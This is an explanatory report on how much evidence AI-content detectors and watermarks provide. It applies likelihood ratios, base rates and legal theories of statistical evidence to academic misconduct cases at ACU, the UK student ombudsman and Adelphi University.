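Proving that a picture is genuine is harder than proving that it is fake. An expert can point to a trace of manipulation, but finding none doesn't prove the picture is genuine, because the expert may have missed one. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a real video of his own speech as a deepfake. The experts working with WITNESS concluded that the video was authentic, but anlen and Wojciak report that they struggled to provide evidence for this. Stronger evidence usually comes from outside the file, such as from other pictures of the same place or from people who were there.

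This asymmetry matters when choosing a threshold. A newsroom that checks every flag against other sources can tolerate some wrong flags to catch more fakes. A platform that hides or labels flagged pictures automatically needs a much lower false positive rate, especially for war photographs, where ordinary test results may not apply. Gavilan also reports a more encouraging result from The New York Times, which tested more than a dozen detectors and chatbots in February 2026 and found them better at confirming real images than at catching fakes. But some of the tools cast doubt on a genuine photograph from the war between Israel and Hamas.

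### Watermarks and provenance records

Watermarks and provenance records provide evidence of a picture's origin that doesn't depend on guessing from how it looks. A watermark is a signal that the maker of an AI tool adds to its output, often invisibly. A provenance record is information attached to a file about where it came from and how it was edited. Sony, for example, sells a system that adds verifiable data when a camera takes a picture, so that others can confirm which camera took it.

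A watermark helped to expose a fake picture about Minab itself. In *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined a picture that appeared to show an on-pitch tribute to the dead girls. It contained a SynthID watermark, which showed that it came from OpenAI's tools. Full Fact also found that neither the kit nor the scene matched photographs of the team's matches that year. The picture was a fake version of a real event, as members of the team had held up school bags in March.

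A valid watermark is much stronger evidence of AI involvement than a detector's flag, because a genuine photograph is very unlikely to contain the signal by accident. But it doesn't show that the scene is false, since someone who asks an AI model to brighten a genuine photograph may get back a watermarked file. Likewise, a camera's record can show where a file came from, but the photographer may have staged the scene or photographed a screen.

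A missing watermark or record is weak evidence of whether a file is real or synthetic. Many AI tools add no watermark, and users can remove some watermarks, as NewsGuard's testers did by cropping pictures they had edited with Google's Gemini. Most cameras attach no verifiable record, and social media platforms often change a file's data during upload.

The absence of a camera record or watermark is weak evidence of whether a picture is synthetic. Suppose 8% of the pictures on a platform are synthetic, 5% of the genuine ones carry a valid camera record and none of the synthetic ones do. Among pictures without a record, 8.4% are synthetic. If 40% of synthetic pictures carry a readable watermark, about 5% of the pictures without one are still synthetic. Absence would be stronger evidence if nearly every camera or AI tool added a mark that survived uploading, but Livernoche and colleagues doubt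 that watermarking can replace detection, since it depends on every developer cooperating.

Lin and colleagues warn that if platforms label some synthetic images, users may assume that unlabelled images are trustworthy. Treating a photograph or video as suspect because it has no camera record is the opposite mistake, and it would count against most witnesses who film with an ordinary phone and send the file through a messaging app.

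## How much a flag proves against one person

A flag on a student's essay can greatly increase the probability that AI wrote it, whereas a missing camera record barely changes the probability that a picture is synthetic. Anyone judging the student needs to know how large the increase is, which depends on both the detector and how likely it was, before the check, that AI wrote the essay.

### The likelihood ratio

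A flag's likelihood ratio is the detector's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. If a detector flags 90% of synthetic essays and 1% of human ones, the ratio is 90, so a synthetic essay is 90 times as likely to receive a flag as a human one. The odds form of Bayes' theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains for use in trials, shows how to apply this ratio:

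posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds describe how likely AI authorship seemed before the flag, and the posterior odds describe how likely it should seem afterwards. If 1% of the essays in a course are synthetic and a hearing board knows nothing else about the student, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 90 gives posterior odds of 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%. The table gives results for other base rates and two other detectors, all with 90% sensitivity.

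| Probability before the flag | After a flag, ratio 10 (f = 9%) | After a flag, ratio 90 (f = 1%) | After a flag, ratio 900 (f = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 48% | 90% |
| 5% | 34% | 83% | 98% |
| 30% | 81% | 97% | 99.7% |

Someone who has tested the detector can state the ratio without having any opinion about the student. The prior has to come from elsewhere.

The lack of a flag is evidence too. A detector with a ratio of 90 misses 10% of synthetic essays and passes 99% of human ones, so a clean result has a ratio of about 0.1. It would lower the probability that an essay is synthetic from 30% to about 4%.

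A flag also doesn't show how far the essay's score was above the threshold. Suppose that 2% of synthetic essays and 0.5% of human ones score just above it, while 88% of synthetic essays and another 0.5% of human ones score much higher. A synthetic essay is then 90 times as likely as a human one to be flagged, but this combines two different figures. It is 4 times as likely to get a borderline score and 176 times as likely to get a high one. If 5% of essays are synthetic, an essay with a borderline score has a 17% chance of being synthetic, and one with a high score has a 90% chance. A board told only that an essay was flagged would estimate 83% in both cases.

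### Reading the error rate as a chance of guilt

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays, an innocent student has a 1% chance of being flagged. The board needs a different number, the chance that a flagged student is innocent. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy, and here it would lead the board to conclude that a flagged student is 99% likely to have used AI.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the mistake with blood from a crime scene. An expert testifies that the defendant's blood matches, and that 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. If there was a 1% chance before the test that the blood was the defendant's, the match raises that chance to only 17%, though a juror might conclude that it is 95%.

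The fallacy gives roughly the right answer when about half of all essays are synthetic. With a likelihood ratio of 90, a prior of 52% gives a posterior of 99%. The mistake therefore does less damage now than it did in 2023, at least in courses where AI writing is common. But even at a base rate of 30%, the student's chance of being innocent is about 2.5%, compared with the 1% that the fallacy gives.

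Defenders of accused students can make the opposite mistake and argue that a flag is worthless because the detector wrongly flags so many other essays. The encyclopedia calls this the defense attorney's fallacy. At a university with 10,000 essays, of which 1% are synthetic, the detector wrongly flags 99 human essays, but a flag still raises the probability that an essay is synthetic from 1% to 48%. That isn't enough to punish anyone, but it is a good reason to look for more evidence.

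### When two detectors agree

A second piece of evidence has its own likelihood ratio, and the board can multiply the two ratios if the pieces are independent. Independent here means that among human essays, a wrong flag from one source doesn't make a wrong result from the other more likely, and that the same holds for right results among synthetic essays. Otherwise, the second ratio has to take account of the first:

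combined ratio = ratio of the first flag × ratio of the second flag among essays that already have the first.

At the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother whose two babies had died suddenly, a paediatrician put the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He squared that figure to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is correct only if the deaths were independent, but a genetic or environmental cause could easily have affected both children. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

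If two detectors each catch 90% of synthetic essays and wrongly flag 1% of human ones, and their errors are independent, two flags have a combined likelihood ratio of 8,100. That raises the probability that an essay is synthetic from 1% to 99%. But if the second detector also flags half of the human essays that the first one wrongly flags, and 95% of the synthetic essays that the first one catches, its flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. The probability then rises from 48% after the first flag to 63% after the second. If the second detector is the same model under another name, its flag adds no evidence.

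Some evidence suggests that detectors err on the same texts. In the 2023 test of 91 TOEFL essays, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, while independent errors would have produced about 3 such essays (0.613^7 × 91). These were weak detectors that often relied on the same property, predictable wording, so the errors of today's products may overlap less.

Agreement between two detectors on ordinary text doesn't measure how often they wrongly flag the same human writing. Russell and colleagues compared GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 88.2% of them. Two accurate detectors would agree about that often because both were usually right. To learn what the second flag adds, a tester would need a large collection of human texts that the first detector had wrongly flagged, and a good detector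 wrongly flags very few.

An instructor who rereads an essay after seeing the flag doesn't provide independent evidence, because smooth paragraphs that seemed normal before the scan may now seem suspicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research showing that context similarly influences how forensic examiners judge fingerprints. An instructor can reduce the problem by writing down an opinion of the essay before running the detector, though the instructor and the detector may still react to the same formulaic style.

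### How well readers recognise AI writing

An experiment by Isley and colleagues shows how much weight an independent reader's opinion deserves. Five admissions officers rated 100 essays on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI", without seeing a detector's result. All the essays answered the same prompt, and the researchers matched those that GPTZero had classified as AI-written with human ones by the applicants' characteristics.

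The officers' ratings had an AUC of 0.70, so an officer would rate a random AI-written essay as more suspicious than a random human-written one about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating, so some of the others must have done better than the average.

The officers suspected about 71% of the AI-written essays and 33% of the human ones, as calculated from the published shares. An officer's suspicion therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 90 for a flag from the detector in the table's middle column. Such a suspicion would raise a 5% probability that an essay is AI-written to about 10%.

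The study has no record of who wrote the essays, so an officer who caught an AI-written essay that GPTZero missed would count as wrong. The true ratio could therefore be somewhat higher, or it could be lower if the same human writing misleads both officers and GPTZero. Either way, an instructor's sense that an essay "sounds like ChatGPT" adds little to a good detector's flag.

Suspicion can still hurt an applicant without any accusation. The more the officers suspected AI, the lower they rated an essay's quality, even after the researchers adjusted for its measured quality and for GPTZero's classification. The classification made no clear difference to the ratings, so the penalty seems to have come from the officers' suspicion, and they suspected a third of the human essays. In the real admissions decisions of 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission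 1.5 percentage points lower, although the program didn't run detectors or hold hearings. The estimate may partly reflect other differences between the applicants.

### Drafts, version history and questions

After a detector flags a student's text, drafts and notes are much better second evidence than another detector's result. A second detector analyzes the same words, so a style that caused the first to flag them wrongly could cause the second to do the same. Drafts and notes show how the student produced the text, and that style shouldn't make them any harder to find.

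Suppose that 70% of honest students can produce a detailed version history showing an essay's sentences being expanded and moved over several days, and that 10% of students who submitted AI text can produce an equally convincing one. The likelihood ratio for a convincing history, comparing AI users with honest students, is 10/70, or 1/7. If 5% of essays are synthetic, the flag raises the probability of AI authorship to 83%, and a convincing history lowers it to 40%. Failing to produce one has a ratio of 3, because it happens with 90% of AI users and 30% of honest students, and it raises the probability from 83% to 93%.

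The 70% and 10% are invented, and the real figures depend on the course. A missing history means little if nobody told students to keep one, since many people write in a program that doesn't save old versions. It means more if the instructor asked the whole class to write in a shared document. A student can also retype an AI-written essay, with pauses and false starts, to create a history that looks genuine.

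Questioning the student can give the board stronger evidence, because the board chooses what evidence to collect. Schnell extends the formula for a detector's lowest possible error, ½(1 − TV), to any strategy of asking questions in an interview. TV then measures how differently authors and non-authors would answer. TV is fixed for a finished essay, but an interviewer can raise it by picking questions that only an author would find easy and by adapting each question to the last answer. An instructor might ask why the student chose an example, where a quotation came from, or whether the argument would still hold under a new assumption.

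However, an interview mainly tests whether the student understands the essay. A student who had AI write it and studied it carefully might do well, while an honest student might do badly because of nerves or because English is their second language. Schnell notes that performance can depend on time pressure and verbal fluency. Someone like Moira Olmsted, who has autism, could be at a disadvantage in an interview as well as with the detector.

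The board also has to decide which two explanations it is comparing. A likelihood ratio of 90 compares an AI-written essay with one that a person wrote without help. If the course allows AI polishing and the student claims to have used AI only for that, this comparison is irrelevant. When Saha and colleagues tested GPTZero on peer reviews, it labeled about 90% of polished human texts "AI" or "mixed". If it also gives one of those labels to 95% of fully AI-written texts, the likelihood ratio between full AI writing and polishing is about 1.06, so the flag can't settle which one happened, though the student's drafts might.

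Schnell separates several claims that a flag can seem to prove: that the text resembles AI writing, that an AI model produced it, that this student used the model, and that doing so broke the rules. Each claim needs its own evidence. A detector's error rates concern only whether AI produced the text, not whether a roommate edited the file or what the instructor allowed.

### Judging a person by a group's statistics

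The base rate in these calculations describes what other people did. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether it is fair to use such figures against an individual.

L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher example, from 1977, is still central to the debate. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid for admission, and there are no tickets or witnesses to show who paid. Any spectator picked at random is 50.1% likely to have come in without paying. A civil court only needs to find a claim more likely than not, so it seems that the organisers could sue every spectator and win, including the 499 who paid. Almost everyone finds this unacceptable, but it is hard to say why.

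The objection to relying on a 50.1% probability also applies to much higher ones. In Charles Nesson's example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people still would not convict him on that alone.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that bare statistics lack a causal connection to the event in dispute. In her example, a weaving taxi forces a driver off the road, and six of every ten taxis in town that night belonged to the Red Cab company. The 60% figure has no causal connection with the accident. If a witness had seen a red taxi, the taxi's colour would explain the testimony. If Red Cab had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help explain the accident. Thomson calls both kinds of evidence individualized.

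Thomson accepts that individualized evidence, such as an eyewitness's testimony, may be wrong more often than a good statistic. But she argues that a jury relying on the taxi numbers alone is right only by luck, much as someone who believes a lottery ticket will lose because most do doesn't know that it will. She thinks it is unjust to impose liability on someone when the verdict, if true, would be true only by luck.

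A detector's flag passes Thomson's test, since AI authorship would cause the wording that triggers the flag. The base rate fails the test, but a board needs both to reach a probability. Because the base rate depends on what the student's classmates did, the same flag from the same detector gives a 48% probability that the essay is synthetic in a course where 1% of essays are, and 97% in a course where 30% are.

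According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some legal scholars think the reluctance to use statistics is just a bias. They point out that eyewitnesses are often unreliable and that courts would make fewer mistakes if they used good statistics. Thomson's critics add that all evidence is statistical, because trusting a witness means relying on how often such witnesses are right. Thomson replies that we can use statistics to judge how strong a causal link is and still require one.

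Others keep the intuition but explain it differently. Dale Nance argues that a court shouldn't find against someone when evidence it would reasonably expect to see is missing. This explanation works poorly for the rodeo, where no better evidence exists, but it fits a board that punishes a student based on a flag without asking for drafts. Christian Dahlman argues that if a court can find against spectators whether or not they paid, the threat of a lawsuit gives nobody an added reason to pay.

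In *Just Probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) tries to reconcile the two sides. He accepts that legal standards of proof are probability thresholds, but argues that working out the right probability requires the kind of causal reasoning Thomson described as well as statistics.

### Two honest applicants

The admissions data contain a real example of the gatecrasher paradox. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. A program that required only "more likely than not" could therefore have found against any international applicant without reading the application.

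*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that real legal cases start from a particular act and try to establish who did it, while the gatecrasher example starts from a person and an unspecified act. The objection fits this case well, since the 69.3% doesn't even indicate which of an applicant's five essays AI supposedly wrote. In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) make the related argument that fitting a profile may support a general claim about a defendant but is not evidence of guilt of the specific crime.

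These arguments rule out a finding based on nationality alone, but they don't settle whether nationality may be used to set the prior once an application is flagged. In the table, each application is one item, and the two groups' shares are the priors, which are combined with evidence of different strengths.

| Evidence against the applicant | International applicant | Domestic applicant |
|---|---|---|
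| None | 69% | 39% |
| An officer's suspicion (ratio 2.1) | 83% | 57% |
| A flag from a weak detector (ratio 10) | 96% | 86% |
| A flag from a good detector (ratio 90) | 99.5% | 98% |

Suppose the program requires a 91% probability that work is synthetic before it finds against anyone, and uses the weak detector, which wrongly flags 9% of human work. Honest international and domestic applicants are equally likely to be flagged. But if the program uses a separate base rate for each group, a flag is enough for a finding against an international applicant but not against a domestic one. An honest international applicant then has a 9% risk of a wrongful finding, while an honest domestic applicant has none.

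Di Bello and O'Neil (2020), in *Profile evidence, fairness, and the risks of mistaken convictions*, argue that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on similar charges. They call this equal protection, and argue that profile evidence violates it while eyewitness testimony and physical traces do not.

The program could avoid the unequal risk by using the overall share of 56.1% as the prior for everyone. A flag from the weak detector would then mean a 93% probability of AI use, which is enough for a finding against either applicant, and every honest applicant would have the same 9% risk of a wrong finding. But about 4% of the findings against international applicants would be wrong, compared with 14% of those against domestic ones, because the two groups use AI at different rates.

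For a disciplinary finding, equal risk seems the better choice. Otherwise, the program would hold other international applicants' AI use against an honest applicant who can't control it. The conflict also lessens as evidence about the individual application gets stronger. With a flag from the good detector, both probabilities are above 98%, so the choice of prior no longer affects the outcome.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that people shouldn't face uneven risks of error because of protected characteristics, but that evening out the risks may require using those characteristics explicitly. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged international applicants more often, which GPTZero doesn't seem to do, a university could even out the risk by setting a higher threshold for flagging their essays.

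### How certain a board should be

Once a board has a probability, it has to decide whether that is high enough to act. One standard answer compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the student broke the rules, C_FP the cost of a wrongful finding and C_FN the cost of a missed offence. A finding against the student has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and no finding has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The finding has the lower expected cost when

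p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongful finding and a missed offence are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. If a wrongful finding is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The ten-to-one ratio recalls the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted.

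The table combines these thresholds with the odds form. It shows how common AI writing must be for a single flag with a ratio of 90 to justify a finding, and how large the ratio must be in a course where 5% of essays are synthetic.

| Cost of a wrongful finding compared with a missed offence | Probability needed | Base rate at which a flag with a ratio of 90 is enough | Ratio needed at a base rate of 5% |
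|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1.1% | 19 |
| 10 times as high | 91% | 10% | 190 |
| 100 times as high | 99% | 53% | 1,900 |

A flag from a good detector would meet the balance-of-probabilities standard at almost any base rate. A flag with a likelihood ratio of ten to one would meet it only where at least one essay in ten is synthetic, if one accepts the base rate as a prior at all.

How heavily to weigh a false accusation against a missed case depends on what happens to the student. An expulsion does far more harm to an innocent student than a request to rewrite the essay. The rule also applies to milder steps. If an unnecessary conversation with an honest student does only a quarter as much harm as failing to talk to one who used AI, the threshold is 20%. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 would then justify a conversation even where only 3 essays in 1,000 are synthetic, though it could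 still be a poor reason to punish the student.

With a 91% threshold, at most 9% of findings of guilt will be wrong on average if the probabilities are accurate. That doesn't mean ten guilty students will go free for every innocent one punished, because the number of missed offences depends on how many cases fall just short of the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about courts. It also reports Laurence Tribe's worry that numerical thresholds would lead jurors to see their role as mechanical and forget its humanizing function. A board that relied only on a detector's score would clearly be treating its role as mechanical.

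Thomson also thinks it matters how bad a mistake would be, but she applies this to whether the evidence is causally tied to guilt. A jury should be surer of that tie when a mistaken conviction would be much worse than a mistaken acquittal. By her standard, a 97% probability that depends heavily on classmates' habits might not be enough for a finding, while strong evidence from drafts might be.

### Policy caps and targets for right flags

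Most universities can't estimate a probability for every student, so they need a general rule for setting a detector's threshold. In the Becker Friedman Institute audit, Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap on the false positive rate. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use*, the institution picks the cap, finds the detector threshold that satisfies it, and checks whether the detector still catches enough AI text.

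This method makes detectors comparable, because a false positive rate of 1% means the same thing on any two products, while a score of 0.9 can mean different things. The table shows how much AI text three detectors missed in the audit under different caps, with the range across four AI models.

| Policy cap | Pangram missed | Originality.ai missed | GPTZero missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0–2.1% | 7.5–51.3% | 100% |
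| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero missed everything when its false positive rate was capped at 0.5%, but almost nothing when the cap was 1%. Its false positive rate stayed at 0.71% across ordinary thresholds, so meeting the 0.5% cap required a threshold so high that the detector flagged nothing. A small change in the cap can therefore reverse a ranking of detectors.

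The audit was too small to test the supposed 0.01% cap, because a single wrong flag on its 1,992 human passages gives a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap. Pangram and Originality.ai both had that rate.

A university could instead set a target for the positive predictive value, such as requiring that 95% of flags be right. This limits the share of flags that are wrong, so the false positive rate it allows depends on the base rate. A cap on the false positive rate limits each innocent student's risk of being flagged, whatever other students do. The table compares a 1% cap with a 95% target for a detector with 90% sensitivity.

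| Base rate | Share of flags that are wrong under a 1% cap | False positive rate allowed by a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 4.7% |
| 75% | 0.4% | 14% |

A university that caps the share of honest students it flags can still make more wrong flags than right ones when AI writing is rare. A target for the share of flags that are correct lets the university flag a larger share of honest students as more students use AI. When AI writing is common, the university can meet that target while flagging one in seven honest students. Students who still write their own essays therefore face a growing risk because of what other students do. This is the same unfairness as using a group's base rate against an honest applicant, but it affects a whole university.

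A target also applies to flags on average, so a detector can meet it even if some of its flags are weak. At a base rate of 30%, about 97% of all flags are right for the detector whose borderline scores had a ratio of 4, which meets the target. But an essay that barely passed the threshold has only a 63% chance of being synthetic. If the board requires 91% for a finding, it has to look at the essay's score or gather other evidence.

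A university can adopt both rules and follow whichever is stricter. With a 1% cap, a 95% target and 90% sensitivity, the target is stricter where fewer than about 17% of essays are synthetic, and the cap is stricter above that. To limit a student's risk over a whole degree, the cap has to be much lower. Keeping the chance of any wrong flag in 40 independent essays at 1% requires a false-flag rate of about 1 in 4,000 per essay.

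Both rules apply to flags, and the number of students wrongly punished depends on what happens after a flag. If the detector has a false positive rate of 1% and the board treats a flag as proof, 1% of honest students will be wrongly found guilty. If the board first checks drafts and questions the students, and this clears nine of every ten honest students flagged, the figure falls to 0.1%.

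## Academic misconduct cases

Some universities have checked drafts and questioned students well, while others have done so badly or not at all. Public cases aren't a fair sample, because a student first has to complain, sue or talk to a journalist, and students who receive a light penalty have less reason to do so. We can't use these cases to estimate how often detectors are wrong, but they show what evidence a panel had besides the detector's flag and who had to prove what.

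### Nearly 6,000 referrals

Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, an ABC story based on internal documents, that Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024. About 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, the deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said that ACU dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved unauthorised or undisclosed AI use.

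These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. AI accounted for half of the confirmed breaches, so at most about 600 AI cases were confirmed, and at most about 1,200 breaches in total. Adding 1,500 dismissals still leaves about 3,300 referrals that the university neither confirmed nor dismissed. Lecturers may have settled many of these as "poor academic practice", a category for minor offences. Or the 90% may be too high, as Broadley suggests, or many AI referrals may have ended in a finding of some other breach.

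Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, was one of the accused. The university asked her to explain in writing why she thought "this might have happened", and took six months to clear her. During that time her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. In another case, Turnitin scored 84% of a paramedic student's essay as AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent the same essay without Turnitin's highlighting. The student replied with dozens of pages of evidence. ACU's integrity officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice Broadley said had ended.

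None of this matched the university's own rules. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, staff guidance from when the detector was in use, told lecturers to include evidence other than the detector's flag in every referral, especially if the score was below 20%. Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence, but Bergin found emails and documents indicating that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

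ACU (2025) told staff that it would "pilot turning off" the detector from 17 March 2025. Bergin reports that the university had found the tool ineffective and known about problems with it for more than a year. Lecturers can still refer students on other evidence, and accusations continued. In September, a student complained online of being accused of using AI to "create someone's heart rate".

### Why the dismissed quarter isn't an error rate

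The quarter of referrals that ACU dismissed doesn't measure the detector's mistakes, because a panel can also dismiss a correct flag when it finds no further evidence. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are synthetic. It flags 900 of the synthetic essays and 100 of the 9,000 human ones, and lecturers refer all 1,000 to a panel. The panel finds further evidence, such as an admission, for 750 of the synthetic essays. It dismisses the other 250 cases, which involve 150 synthetic essays and 100 human ones.

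| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 100 wrong flags out of 9,000 human essays | 1.1% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 100 wrong flags out of 1,000 flags | 10% |
| Share of referrals dismissed | 250 dismissals out of 1,000 referrals | 25% |

Of the 250 students whose cases the panel dismissed, 150 had submitted AI text. A panel that treated every flag as proof would dismiss no cases and would penalize 100 innocent students. The share of cases dismissed therefore depends on both how much evidence the panel requires and how often the detector errs.

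The real figure is even further from an error rate, because ACU's referrals included cases that had nothing to do with AI, and lecturers could refer work that the detector had never scanned. A policy of dismissing every case that rests only on a flag also increases dismissals, whether or not the flags are right. A panel may also dismiss a case in which AI did write the text, for example because the student had disclosed it. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of human-written essays the detector scanned, which none of the reported figures include.

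The Daily Perspective's *How Australian Universities' War on AI Cheating Became War on Trust* (2026) nevertheless states that ACU "wrongly accused 6,000 students of AI cheating" and that 90% of the cases were overturned or unsubstantiated. Bergin's report gives 6,000 as the number of referrals of every kind and 90% as the share that related to AI. The quarter that ACU dismissed comes to 1,500 referrals, or fewer if the total is overstated. The number of innocent students could be lower, because some students whose cases ACU dismissed may have used AI, or higher, if ACU wrongly found others guilty.

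### The student ombudsman in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), an ombudsman that reviews whether the university acted fairly and reached a reasonable decision. In July 2025, it published summaries of six complaints involving AI. It upheld two, partly upheld one and rejected two, and the sixth was settled.

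One of the two complaints that the OIA upheld came from an autistic student, whose case appears in its *AI and academic misconduct*. The university had a detector's report and compared the essay with the student's other work. The student supplied planning notes and pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own. The panel gave the essay zero. The OIA found that the panel had not properly considered the student's evidence, had withheld some of its own evidence, and had not explained its decision. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

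The OIA was satisfied that the panel in this case had examined the essay itself and not only the detector's report. The fault was therefore different from the one described in Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025), which introduces the summaries with universities that "relied too heavily on detection software".

The panel should have given the earlier wrong flag more attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of honest students write in a style that gets half of their essays flagged, and that the detector flags 0.5% of essays by other honest students. The average false positive rate is then about 1.5%. But an honest student who has already received one wrong flag has about a two-in-three chance of belonging to the first group, and therefore about a 34% chance of a wrong flag on the next essay. If the detector catches 90%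 of synthetic essays, a flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by about 60 for an average student, but by less than three for this one. A panel that knows about an earlier wrong flag therefore can't safely rely on the detector's average error rate.

The other upheld complaint came from an international student whose coursework Turnitin had flagged. The university called the student to a viva, an oral examination, without first sharing its evidence. The student had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and thought this was allowed because English was not their first language. The viva took place a significant amount of time after submission and tested the student's knowledge of the subject, but the examiners never asked how the student had done the work. The OIA recommended that the university offer to reconsider the case.

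In the partly upheld complaint, another international student told a viva panel about using Google to find synonyms. The university recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA found no such admission in the transcript. The university had also not asked for notes and drafts, although its own procedures required it to. Nor had it considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. However, the OIA accepted a separate finding of collusion because the student had received more help from another person than the proofreading policy allowed.

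In one of the rejected complaints, the decisive evidence was the student's own admission to examiners in a viva that AI had helped with a dissertation. The student had not declared this on the submission form. The OIA considered the mark of zero reasonable because the university had also reviewed draft notes and had already pointed the student to its AI rules in a previous misconduct case.

In the other rejected complaint, an MBA student argued that a detector showed AI had partly written the university's feedback on a dissertation. The OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how the work was marked. It warned that detectors "can be unreliable", applying the same caution to a result that supported the student's case.

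These six cases don't show how often universities get AI cases wrong, because the OIA chose them for the lessons they offer. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* cites them as evidence of a wider fairness crisis, but counts four summaries instead of six and says three of the four went at least partly against the university. The OIA found 61% of complaints about academic discipline not justified, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, which also says generative AI had "not been an area of rapid growth" in the OIA's work. A low number of complaints doesn't prove that mistakes are rare either, because many universities give a warning or training for a first offence.

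### Who has to prove what

The OIA's *Casework note* says the university has to prove misconduct on the balance of probability. The OIA asks universities to tell students in writing what they may have done wrong, and to share all the evidence, including detector reports, before any meeting. Panels should invite students to supply notes and drafts, take account of disability and language, and allow for how long ago the student wrote the work. They should also give reasons for the finding and the penalty.

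In practice, universities often reverse the burden of proof. The university in the Grammarly case held it against the student that they "had not shown that they had written the work themselves". At ACU, Madeleine had to explain an allegation whose basis she didn't know. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the University of Melbourne's student magazine *Farrago*, describes a student whose essay Turnitin scored as more than 50% AI-written. The only other evidence was inconsistent referencing. At a five-minute hearing, the student was asked only whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated.

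An honest student can't usefully answer that question without knowing how Turnitin's model works, but could probably explain where an argument came from or why they moved a paragraph. In this case, the officer conceded that the technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation a week later.

In a base-rate calculation, a flag from a good detector can be enough to meet the balance of probability, but the OIA still asks for a range of evidence. This is sensible because a panel rarely knows the detector's false positive rate for the kind of writing it is judging, let alone for a particular student.

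### Newby v. Adelphi

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support program for students with autism had helped with it. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported Newby for misconduct.

Oelze had other reasons too. According to Newsday, he wrote that the essay lacked the voice he associated with Newby "or any college student". He also said that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, but Newby said he had told Oelze about grammar help from a tutor. Newby's parents had run the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and reported a 0% chance that AI had written it. The university ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop, and a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. His mother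 told Newsday that the family spent six figures on legal costs.

On 28 January 2026, the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record. The case was heard in the Supreme Court in Nassau County, which is a New York State trial court despite its name, though some reports call it federal. Newby had brought an Article 78 petition, which asks a court to review whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules (LCW, *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record*, 2026).

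Marber gave four main reasons, all about how Adelphi had handled the case:

1. An email that Oelze sent to Newby after the finding undermined the charge.
2. Adelphi had not allowed Newby an adviser of his choice, although its code of conduct promised one.
3. The academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, had not considered the results from the two other detectors.
4. LaCombe had issued the original decision and then also ruled on the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

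Oelze's email also shows how a student can be found responsible without anyone clearly having made that decision. LaCombe notified Newby that "Oelze has found you responsible". The next day, Oelze wrote that he had expected LaCombe's office to consider the file and reach its own decision, but the system seemed to treat Newby as responsible unless he contested the claim again. LaCombe later wrote, in the message denying Newby's appeal, that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence and found it sufficient.

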